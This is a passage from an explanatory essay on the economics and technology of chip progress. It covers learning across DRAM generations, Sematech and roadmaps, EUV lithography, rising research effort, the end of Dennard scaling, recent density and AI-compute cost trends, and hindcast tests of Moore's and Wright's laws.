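Each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the one before. Irwin and Klenow tested whether a company's experience with one generation lowered its costs on the next. They found a sizeable effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. The estimated effect from 16K to 64K was also large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so two may be a slight undercount. However, seven companies without earlier production experience successfully entered the DRAM market at the 64K stage, while five left it, which suggests that such experience was not essential.

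*Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found a very different result for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Learning across generations was "pervasive", and the paper suggested that this could explain why Intel kept its lead in that market through several generations. EPROM makers also learned from their rivals' production, but they learned mainly from their own.

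The two results may both be right, since they concern different products. Experience should carry over more when a new chip shares more of its manufacturing steps with the old one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because economists also disagree about the same DRAM chips. Irwin and Klenow found no carry-over from 64K to 256K chips, while Siebert's 2010 paper found that each doubling of a company's experience with 64K chips reduced the cost of its 256K chips by 12.7%. Irwin and Klenow combined old and new output into a single measure of experience, while Siebert estimated a separate effect for the old chips.

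Siebert also found that the benefit disappeared after one generation. Similarly, *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that experience with the previous generation made companies more likely to adopt a new manufacturing process, but found no evidence that experience with older technologies did.

Knowledge that lasts for only one generation of chips could still support a long trend, because each generation would prepare companies for the next. But this explains which companies are likely to make the next generation well, not how that generation comes to exist. Irwin and Klenow concluded that fast learning on each chip strengthened the case for learning as a source of economic growth, while the lack of strong carry-over between chips weakened it.

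Yield also cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 10% to 100% gives ten times as many working chips per wafer, or 3.3 doublings. Between the 4K and 16M generations, the capacity of a chip grew 4,096-fold, or 12 doublings. Lower defect density also allowed larger chips, but Moore had attributed only about a quarter of the doublings up to 1975 to chip size. The rest of the growth required finer lines and better designs. Mowery told the National Research Council workshop that design had constrained the industry more than manufacturing had.

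Learning within a generation is well documented, and it made each new chip cheap enough to sell in large numbers. But it did not produce the next chip, which took a separate investment. In *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, Siebert and Zulehner (2009) treat innovation for each generation of DRAM as a sunk cost, meaning money a company cannot recover once spent. Between 1975 and 1995, a new generation of memory chips arrived about every three and a half years, and each started with low yields.

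## Shared targets and growing research effort in the chip industry

Each generation of memory chips needed its own investment, yet new generations arrived at fairly regular intervals. One explanation is that companies came to treat Moore's law as a schedule. They did not at first, and Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. By the mid-1980s, however, people in the industry equated its pace of development with the law, and competition from Japan had made falling behind expensive.

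### How competition enforced the pace

American companies dominated the chip industry until the late 1970s. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba) together in a research programme. The government contributed $250 million, about 40% of the cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three quarters of the world market for DRAM.

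Japanese manufacturers gained much of their lead with the 64K chip. American manufacturers tried to build it with techniques they would need for the 256K chip, and nearly all of them ran into unforeseen problems. Japanese manufacturers improved their 16K designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. A few years before, the American delays would probably have postponed the whole generation of chips because buyers had no other suppliers, but this time Japanese manufacturers won the market. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly, at enormous cost.

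Falling chip prices made it costly for companies to release chips late, and ambitious designs that attempted too much at once tended to be late. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of DRAM chips doubled about every 26 months. Competition explains why companies kept pace with one another, but not why density doubled about every two years rather than every one or four.

### Sematech and the technology roadmaps

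In 1987 and 1988, 14 American chip makers responded by forming Sematech, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. The US Defense Department paid half, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*. The consortium admitted only American companies and turned away NEC, which had a factory in the United States. Much of its work aimed to strengthen chip makers' equipment suppliers. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

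American chip makers had regained the lead by the early 1990s, as MIT Technology Review's *Lessons from Sematech* (2011) recounts, but it is hard to say how much Sematech contributed. Irwin and Klenow (1996) found that its members reduced their own research spending compared with other companies. This could be a sign of success. If ten companies each planned to spend $10 million on the same tests, running the tests once and sharing the results would save $90 million without losing any knowledge. Flamm and Wang found errors in the published results and repeated the analysis with more companies and more years. Many of their estimates also pointed to lower spending by members, but most were too imprecise to settle the matter. They also note that members paid more than before after federal funding ended in 1996, so the companies evidently thought Sematech was worth the money. These findings do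 not show whether Sematech made chips improve faster.

Sematech's more lasting contribution may have been a timetable. To print finer lines, a chip maker needs new lithography machines, new chemicals, more accurate masks and better inspection tools at the same time, mostly from different suppliers. Working to the same dates reduces the risk that a supplier finishes two years early and has nobody to sell to, or finishes two years late and holds up everyone else.

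In the early 1990s Sematech sponsored a national roadmap for this purpose, and in 1999 it became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). For each future generation, the roadmap listed technical requirements, such as line widths and acceptable defect levels, and the year the industry would need them. An equipment maker could look up what its next machine had to do. Colours showed whether anyone knew how to meet each requirement. Red meant no manufacturable solution was known, and engineers called the years when red cells filled the tables the "red brick wall".

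*Will Future Measurement Needs of the Semiconductor Industry Be Met?* cites an estimate that in 2003 American chip producers were $1.5 billion short of the research funds they needed to meet the roadmap's goals.

### Evidence that the target changed the pace

Moore's law is often cited as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every company expects its rivals and suppliers to deliver the next generation of technology in two years, each has a reason to spend as much as it needs to be ready by then.

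The best evidence comes from the 1990s, when the industry changed its target. Flamm (2018) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that chip manufacturing advances in steps called technology nodes, each with its own generation of lithography equipment and materials. A new node typically cut the smallest printable feature by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same, the cost of a transistor also halves. Until the mid-1990s, new nodes arrived about every three years, which implies that costs fell 21% a year. Sematech's roadmap aimed to speed this up, and nodes then began to arrive every two years, which implies a fall of 29% a year. The faster pace lasted for over a decade.

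Flamm concludes that coordination apparently quickened the pace, but he also describes how Intel was speeding up at the same time to catch up with its rivals. Intel had left the DRAM business in 1985 and fallen up to three years behind the leading memory makers in manufacturing. It began adopting new nodes every two years, while the rest of the industry still took three, and caught up in 1997. Some of the acceleration might therefore have happened without a roadmap.

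Shared targets also cannot explain the early decades of growth, because component counts grew exponentially from 1959, long before anyone used Moore's Law as a schedule. Companies are more likely to adopt a target that their engineers already think is feasible, so a target that the industry meets may have had little effect on the result.

An industry can miss even a target that everyone in it accepts. Chipmakers had repeatedly offset the rising cost of processing silicon by moving to larger wafers, which let a factory make more chips in each pass. In 2005 Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with its 22-nanometre node, but it introduced that node in 2012 on the existing 300-millimetre wafers. By 2017 the larger wafers looked unlikely ever to appear.

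### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The long development of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows more clearly what a target can and cannot do. In lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with resist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A developer washes away part of the resist, and etching then copies the pattern into the layer below. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

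smallest line width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for closely packed lines printed in a single exposure. The best machines before EUV used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. The first EUV production machines used a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, so they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide with the same k.

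Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors absorb it too, so engineers had to build mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and polish them to atomic smoothness. These mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, which leaves about 3% after ten reflections (0.7^10).

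Because so much light is lost, the source must be powerful. Engineers eventually developed one that fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Chip makers wanted about 250 watts, enough to expose roughly 125 wafers an hour. Early machines could manage only about 10 watts. At that power, the same exposure would take 25 times as long, and a machine would process only five wafers an hour. This shortage of power delayed EUV for years.

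The resist caused a different problem. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the older machines, so the same energy arrives in a fourteenth as many photons. Photons land at random, and the relative variation in their number is about 1/√N, where N is the average. The count varies by 1% at a spot that receives 10,000 photons on average and by almost 4% at one that receives 700. Some spots get too little light, which can leave a hole closed or a line broken. Longer exposures reduce the variation but slow the machine down.

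In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chips made with EUV reached volume production around 2019, about 33 years later. In the early 2000s, Intel had planned to use EUV in production from about 2007, so it arrived roughly 12 years late.

Several groups paid for the work. American government laboratories carried out early research, and from 1997 a group of chip makers led by Intel contributed about $250 million to continue it. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. In 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute €1.38 billion to its research, including work on 450-millimetre wafers, and bought 23% of its shares. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel describes ASML's position in advanced lithography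 as a near monopoly.

The roadmap gave the industry a reason to keep funding EUV through these delays, but it did not solve the technical problem of raising the light source's power from 10 watts to 250. Chip makers kept to their two-year cycle for several more nodes by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing a single layer in several exposures. Their shared target was a rate of improvement, so they could miss the date for one technology and still stay on schedule with another. This was expensive because they had to develop several technologies at once.

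### Measuring research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research the doubling required. They started from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by the number of transistors on a processor. It assumes that this number doubles every two years, which is a 1.41-fold increase each year, or 35% a year compounded continuously. To measure research effort, it divides the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. For example, if the companies spent $1 billion in a year when that income was $50,000, their effort would count as 20,000 researchers. Because the spending includes equipment and materials, the result measures how many researchers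 the money could have hired, not how many people worked on chips.

By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. This is an average decline of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

| | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Growth per unit of effort | Annual growth | Doubling time |
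|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% | 2 years |
| 2014 | 18 | 1.9% | 35% | 2 years |
| 2014 productivity with 1971 effort | 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 36 years |

The last row shows how much the trend had come to depend on the larger research effort. At 2014 productivity, as many researchers as there were in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to achieve the next doubling. This is not an estimate of how long a doubling would have taken if effort had stayed constant since 1971. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly because effort rose so quickly, as researchers used up the easier improvements sooner. With less research, the industry would have made fewer improvements by 2014, but more of the easy ones would have remained.

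Researchers also had much better tools by 2014. As Flamm points out, cheaper chips made computer modelling and design cheaper, which helped engineers make the next chips. Research productivity fell despite this feedback.

### Objections to the measure

The result depends on which research spending is counted. Chip companies also do research that has little to do with transistor density, and semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, effort grew eightfold instead of 18-fold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold increase. Their figure for Intel alone was 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

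In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues tried to show that reasonable corrections could eliminate the effect. They first halved the eightfold figure, assuming that much semiconductor research now concerns things such as sensors and solar cells. They cancelled the remaining fourfold increase by supposing that the most talented people had moved to software and that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas as before. Finally, they supposed that older, more bureaucratic companies made researchers half as effective, which would mean that ideas had become easier to find.

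These numbers were hypothetical, and Guzey and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that the required effort had stayed constant. The adjustment for talent is the most doubtful. Bloom and colleagues had already argued that less talented researchers earn less, so measuring effort by spending accounts for differences in ability. Guzey and colleagues objected that pay varies far less than talent does. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. The blog Nintil argues that this objection is weaker for the chip industry than for universities, because competition should push companies to pay people closer to what they are worth.

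If companies need twice as many researchers because bureaucracy has slowed them down, the same progress does take twice as much effort, so adjusting for bureaucracy does not correct a measurement error. The adjustment matters for judging whether good ideas are running out, but not for forecasting how much effort the next doubling will take.

The definition of an idea is also open to dispute. Bloom and his co-authors defined ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues calculated that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors that engineers added each year grew far faster than the number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* made a similar point about an earlier draft of Bloom's paper, which had put the increase in research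 effort at 25-fold. It described that increase as unsurprising, since researchers were now doubling the density of a chip already 32 million times as dense as in 1970.

Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit and that they were asking whether exponential growth was becoming harder to achieve. This answer suits Moore's law, which is a claim about percentage growth. The evidence from chips can't show as much as the title of their paper suggests, but the finding that each doubling took more effort than the last does not depend on what counts as an idea.

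Kressel argues that transistor density is a poor measure of progress on its own, because engineers also improved the connections between chips, their packaging and their power use. If companies devoted a growing share of their research to these improvements, productivity in chip-making as a whole fell by less than productivity in adding transistors. This is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. Even by the eightfold figure, research effort doubled about every 14 years.

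### The cost of factories

Factories also became more expensive, but since the 1990s their cost has risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts, which is a doubling every four years. Moore put the cost of a new factory at more than $2 billion in 1995, so under Rock's law it would have reached about $64 billion by 2015. Samsung's new factory that year cost about $14 billion. In 2024 TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each. Building there costs more than in Taiwan, but even this figure implies a doubling only about every eight years since 1995.

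Factory costs grew more slowly than Rock's law predicts, but still enough to exclude most companies. Kressel puts the cost of a state-of-the-art plant at more than $10 billion and names only six companies that can make the most advanced chips in volume. A company has to sell an enormous number of chips to recover that cost, so as factories became more expensive, the market could support fewer companies at the leading edge.

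The exponential growth in transistor counts therefore depended on exponential, though much slower, growth in research effort and factory costs. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times, growing by about 7% a year. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, written around the turn of the century, put the silicon chip industry's growth at 15% a year over the previous decade. An industry growing that fast could afford such an increase in research for a long time. Anyone who extrapolated the transistor trend was also assuming that companies would keep paying for the growth in research and factory costs.

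## The end of clock-speed growth and the state of chip progress in 2026

For about three decades, each new processor had more transistors and a faster clock than the last. The clock is the signal that sets how many steps a processor takes each second. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept growing because the two trends had depended on different things.

### Dennard scaling

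A transistor uses a little energy each time it switches, and that energy becomes heat. Packing twice as many transistors into the same area should therefore double the heat, unless each one uses less energy. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM worked out how to keep the heat constant, a method now called Dennard scaling. They divided every dimension of a transistor and every voltage by the same factor, k, and multiplied the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by k. The smaller transistor then behaves like the larger one, only faster.

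The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to capacitance (the charge a circuit stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of k, so the energy falls by a factor of k³. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical k for one generation of chips.

| Property | Scales as | Change when k = 1.4 |
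|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 1/k | 0.71x |
| Area | 1/k² | 0.51x |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71x |
| Clock speed | k | 1.4x |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36x |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51x |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96x |
| Power per unit area | 1 | no change |

Each transistor switches 1.4 times as often but uses 0.36 times the energy per switch, so its power halves. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area at the same total power. The IBM team tested the rules with k = 5, shrinking a transistor's channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. When they plotted the small transistor's currents and voltages on axes scaled down by five, the curves closely matched those of the large one.

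### Why voltages stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold. The rate of growth depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so it did not scale as transistors shrank. If leakage rises tenfold for every 0.1-volt cut, two generations of Dennard scaling would lower a threshold of 0.4 volts to about 0.2 and increase leakage 100-fold.

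Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in the original paper. Cooling the chip in proportion would reduce the leakage, but a single generation of scaling would require cooling it from room temperature to about −60°C, which would disrupt the other scaling rules. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for chips up to 2004. They discussed the problem at length and expected it to stay manageable until then, which was about right. Like Moore in 1975, they could anticipate a break in the trend because they knew which part of it had a limit.

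A chip's supply voltage has to stay well above its transistors' threshold voltage for them to switch quickly, so a lower limit on the threshold in practice also limits how far the supply voltage can fall. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage fell in proportion to line width from the mid-1990s, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation. It was then about 1.3 volts, and it hardly fell afterwards. If voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules, power per unit area doubles every generation (k² for transistor density × 1/k for capacitance × k for clock speed = k², where k is about 1.4). Even if designers also hold clock speed constant, power per unit area rises 1.4-fold.

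Chips were already running hot by then. Designers had been doubling clock speeds every generation, rather than raising them 1.4-fold, partly by dividing the work into shorter steps. As a result, power per unit area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, even though voltages had fallen for much of that time. Voltages stalled first, and clock speeds kept rising until the heat became unmanageable, which may explain why some writers date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2000 and others to 2005 or later.

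Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. Clock speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 GHz (billions of cycles a second), and the fastest processors still reach only about 6 GHz. If clock speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years from 3 GHz in 2005, they would have reached nearly 90 GHz by 2025.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because adding ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This holds for a chip whose transistors all switch at an ever faster rate. Designers avoided overheating by holding clock speeds steady and leaving parts of the chip, known as dark silicon, idle. To offset a 1.4-fold rise in power, about 30% of the transistors must be idle at any moment.

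### Cores, specialised processors and packaging

When clock speeds stopped rising, manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits need less voltage. If the voltage can fall by 20%, each operation takes 36% less energy (0.8² = 0.64). But extra cores speed up a program only where its work can be divided. A program that spends 10% of its time on steps that must run in sequence can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it has.

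Training a neural network is easy to split into parts that run at the same time, because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on one another. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they have thousands of simple arithmetic units. Manufacturers later added tensor cores to GPUs, which are circuits built specifically for multiplying such tables. The end of clock-speed growth therefore did far less harm to AI than to programs that run one step at a time.

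Designers also reduced the precision of the numbers that chips compute with. A 16-bit number takes half the storage of a 32-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is smaller. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning chips rose 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that tensor cores and special number formats provided further gains. This source of progress is limited because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit.

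Packaging matters more now partly because of another problem described in the 1974 paper. Shrinking a wire along with the transistors doesn't reduce the time a signal takes to travel along it, so moving data takes up a growing share of computing time. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and place them next to the processor, which shortens the distance data has to travel. They also join processors together. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, combine two large chips in one package, which doubles the number of transistors in the product without making them denser.

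### Computations per joule

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2011 that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. A single exponential seemed to fit the data extremely well, and he did not examine the years after 2000 separately. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* explains that when he did, the doubling time for those years was 2.6 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. It was already a decade old in 2011, but the close fit over the whole period had hidden it. Over ten years, computations per joule increase 83-fold at the original rate and 14-fold at the slower one.

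Koomey's figures are for computers at full output. In Electronic Design in 2016, he and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD argued that this was the wrong measure for most machines, which run at their peak only 1 to 2% of the time. They proposed "typical-use" efficiency, which includes the energy a computer uses while idle. This had doubled every 1.7 years since 2008 for AMD's notebook processors, close to the old pace.

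A hypothetical notebook computer shows why this gain was possible and why it can't last. The notebook draws 10 watts for 2% of the time and 1 watt when idle, averaging 1.18 watts. Cutting idle power to 0.1 watts lowers the average to 0.3 watts, a fourfold improvement. Cutting idle power to zero lowers the average to 0.2 watts, and any further reduction has to come from better peak efficiency. Koomey and Naffziger acknowledged this limit.

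The new measure suits laptops, whose owners care about battery life, but it is of little use for the machines that train AI models, which run close to full output for weeks. Koomey and Naffziger noted that peak efficiency remained the relevant trend for large data-centre operators such as Google. The peak efficiency of AI chips has grown somewhat faster than the post-2000 average. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts its doubling time at two years.

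### Density and cost per transistor

TSMC's newest process in volume production is N2, its 2-nanometre technology, though such names no longer give the size of anything on the chip. According to Tom's Hardware, production started in the last quarter of 2025, and N2 has 15% more transistors per unit area than the previous generation for chips that mix logic with memory and analogue circuits, and up to 20% more for logic alone. Earlier gains were much larger. By TSMC's figures, its 7-nanometre process had three times the logic density of its 16-nanometre process.

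The next density gains are also modest. A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, should increase density by up to 10%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that TSMC now expects volume production in 2027, although it says the process will be ready in 2026 and the timing depends on customers. A14, due in 2028, should be about 20% denser than N2. A gain of 20% in three years implies a doubling time of more than 11 years. On Moore's two-year schedule, density would almost triple in three years.

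Whether transistors are still getting cheaper is harder to establish, because the answer depends on wafer cost as well as density. If density doubles and a wafer costs 1.4 times as much, each transistor costs 0.7 times as much as before. If density and wafer cost both rise by 20%, the cost per transistor stays the same.

Google's Milind Shah said in a 2023 conference course that this 0.7-fold reduction had stalled at the 28-nanometre generation, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012, and that costs had stayed flat since. Tom's Hardware reported the claim in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. PC Gamer was sceptical in *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, but noted that in Google's data, 5- and 3-nanometre transistors cost slightly more than 28-nanometre ones. Zvi Or-Bach had predicted the stall in 2014, though he had a commercial interest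 in the conclusion because his company, MonolithIC 3D, develops three-dimensional chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors.

The earlier evidence was thin. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all the graphs of rising costs to a single report by the consultancy IBS, according to Cadence, which makes chip-design software. IBS had used a model because manufacturers publish so little. Intel said its own costs were still on track. Sekar (2016) claimed in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* that new data confirmed MonolithIC 3D's prediction, but that data also came from IBS. Google's figures are stronger evidence because Google buys advanced chips, but the prices it pays include the manufacturer's profit. A stall is likely on this evidence, at least for TSMC's customers, though its exact date is less certain.

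Customers still have reasons to pay for newer processes. TSMC says N2P, an improved version of N2, uses 36% less power than the previous generation at the same speed. For a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, this power saving can be worth more than a cheaper transistor.

### AI computing per dollar

AI computing has kept getting cheaper even though transistor costs have been flat. Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. Developers who can use shorter numbers therefore gain more than this figure suggests.

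Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as Blackwell chips took over the market. An analyst with data only up to mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had almost ended. Three years is a short period for a trend with such large jumps, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 has 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which is also about 49% a year over nine years.

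*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower rate, around 1.3x a year, but it was published before most of the Blackwell jump. Genewein and colleagues' figure of 1.5x a year covers six decades and very different chips, so its match with Epoch AI's figure is partly a coincidence. The choice of rate matters for long forecasts, because after ten years 1.3x a year gives a 14-fold improvement and 1.5x gives 58-fold.

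Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google designs for its own data centres, has two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. Nvidia could raise performance per dollar by cutting its prices, without any technical progress. All these figures use the peak performance on the specification sheet, which real training runs don't reach.

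### Whether Moore's law has ended

| Quantity | Recent trend | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Little growth since the mid-2000s | |
| Transistor density | Doubling in about 11 years, at the planned 2025–2028 rate | Calculated from TSMC |
| Cost per transistor | Roughly flat since about 2012 | Google, via Tom's Hardware |
| Computations per joule, all computers | Doubling every 2.6 years after 2000 | Koomey |
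| Computations per joule, AI chips | Doubling every 2 years | Rahman |
| AI computing per dollar | Doubling every 1.7 years, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |

Or-Bach argues that Moore's law ended when transistor costs stopped falling. Sekar, writing for the same company, accepted that manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a device, but not at a lower cost. This reading is closest to Moore's original claim, because his 1965 forecast was about the number of components on a chip that minimized the cost of each one. Others apply the law to newer measures. Koomey and Naffziger wrote that energy savings in typical use had "put us back on the Moore's Law curve" for a few more years, and Genewein and colleagues credit the six-decade trend in computing per dollar to Moore's law "and related improvements".

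Both readings fit the data because they concern different quantities. For AI, computing per dollar and per joule matter more than density, so the second reading is more useful. It is also easier to abuse, because someone who chooses the measure after the fact can nearly always find one that is still rising. Changing the measure is reasonable if buyers always cared about the new quantity and the old data can be recalculated in the same terms. Computing per dollar meets both conditions, but transistors per package mostly does not.

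The new trend has different causes. If transistors no longer get cheaper, a dollar can buy more computing only if designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor or sellers accept lower margins. Moore called the first of these "cleverness" in 1975 and expected it to run out sooner than the gains from smaller components. Half a century of shrinking transistors is therefore weak evidence about how long AI computing will keep getting cheaper at the current rate.

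## A test of Moore's and Wright's laws on 62 technologies

The chip trend is a single case, so it can't show how often exponential trends last. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used data on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer, to test which of several formulas best predicted their costs.

The test measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. To be included, a technology needed at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and cost (or price). The longest series covered 39 years. Cost per unit is a crude measure because the unit had to keep the same function, but its quality could change. For example, a transistor on a modern chip performs very differently from one sold singly in the 1960s.

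### Forecasting from past data only

Each formula relates cost to something different.

| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

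Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data before it. For a series that runs from 1960 to 1990, they could fit a formula to the data before 1970, forecast the later years and compare the forecasts with the actual costs, then repeat this from 1971, 1972 and so on. A formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits past data better, but hindcasting tests whether it also forecasts better.

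Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were erratic, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in cost is due to each.

Among the other five formulas, Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula, which attributes progress to economies of scale, did worse over short periods, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones. Moore's law also did somewhat worse than Wright's law over long periods, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

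All five formulas had errors that grew at similar rates. Using middle values from their results, the typical error follows this equation:

√|log₁₀(actual cost / forecast cost)| = 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

| Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09x |
| 5 | 1.2x |
| 10 | 1.5x |
| 20 | 2.8x |

A typical ten-year forecast is therefore too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The most predictable technologies included beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium.

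### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out what follows from this. Suppose cumulative production grows as exp(gt), where t is time in years, and cost falls as cumulative production to the power −w. Then:

cost = a × (exp(gt))^(−w) = a × exp(−wgt)

This is a Moore-type trend, in which cost falls at the constant rate wg. For example, if cumulative production grows 40% a year, g is 0.336 (the natural logarithm of 1.4). With w at 0.32, as in the earlier example of a 20% cost decline per doubling, wg is about 0.108, so cost falls about 10% a year.

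Nagy and colleagues' direct estimates of w for each technology closely matched the values they calculated from the growth of production and the fall in cost. This confirms that the two laws nearly coincide in their data, but it doesn't show whether production or time caused costs to fall.

The table below shows how far the forecasts diverge if annual output stays at its latest level. After steady 40% annual growth, that level is about 29% of everything made so far.

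| Years after growth stops | Cumulative production (start = 1) | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 75% | 58% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65% | 34% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 54% | 12% |

After ten years the cost under Wright's law is nearly twice the cost under Moore's law, and after twenty it is almost five times as high. If production speeds up instead, the cost is lower under Wright's law, because only that law then implies a faster fall. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that their database had too few technologies with non-exponential production to distinguish between the laws.

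Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 products and technologies and a different statistical model. The two laws again performed about equally well, even though the test gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

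Lafond and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reached different conclusions. One found Wright's law far better than Moore's. In the other, costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They suggest choosing between the laws according to the question. Moore's law is simpler and just as good for forecasting costs if present trends continue. Predicting what would happen if production changed requires Wright's law, and the prediction holds only if production actually causes costs to fall.

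### The range around a ten-year forecast

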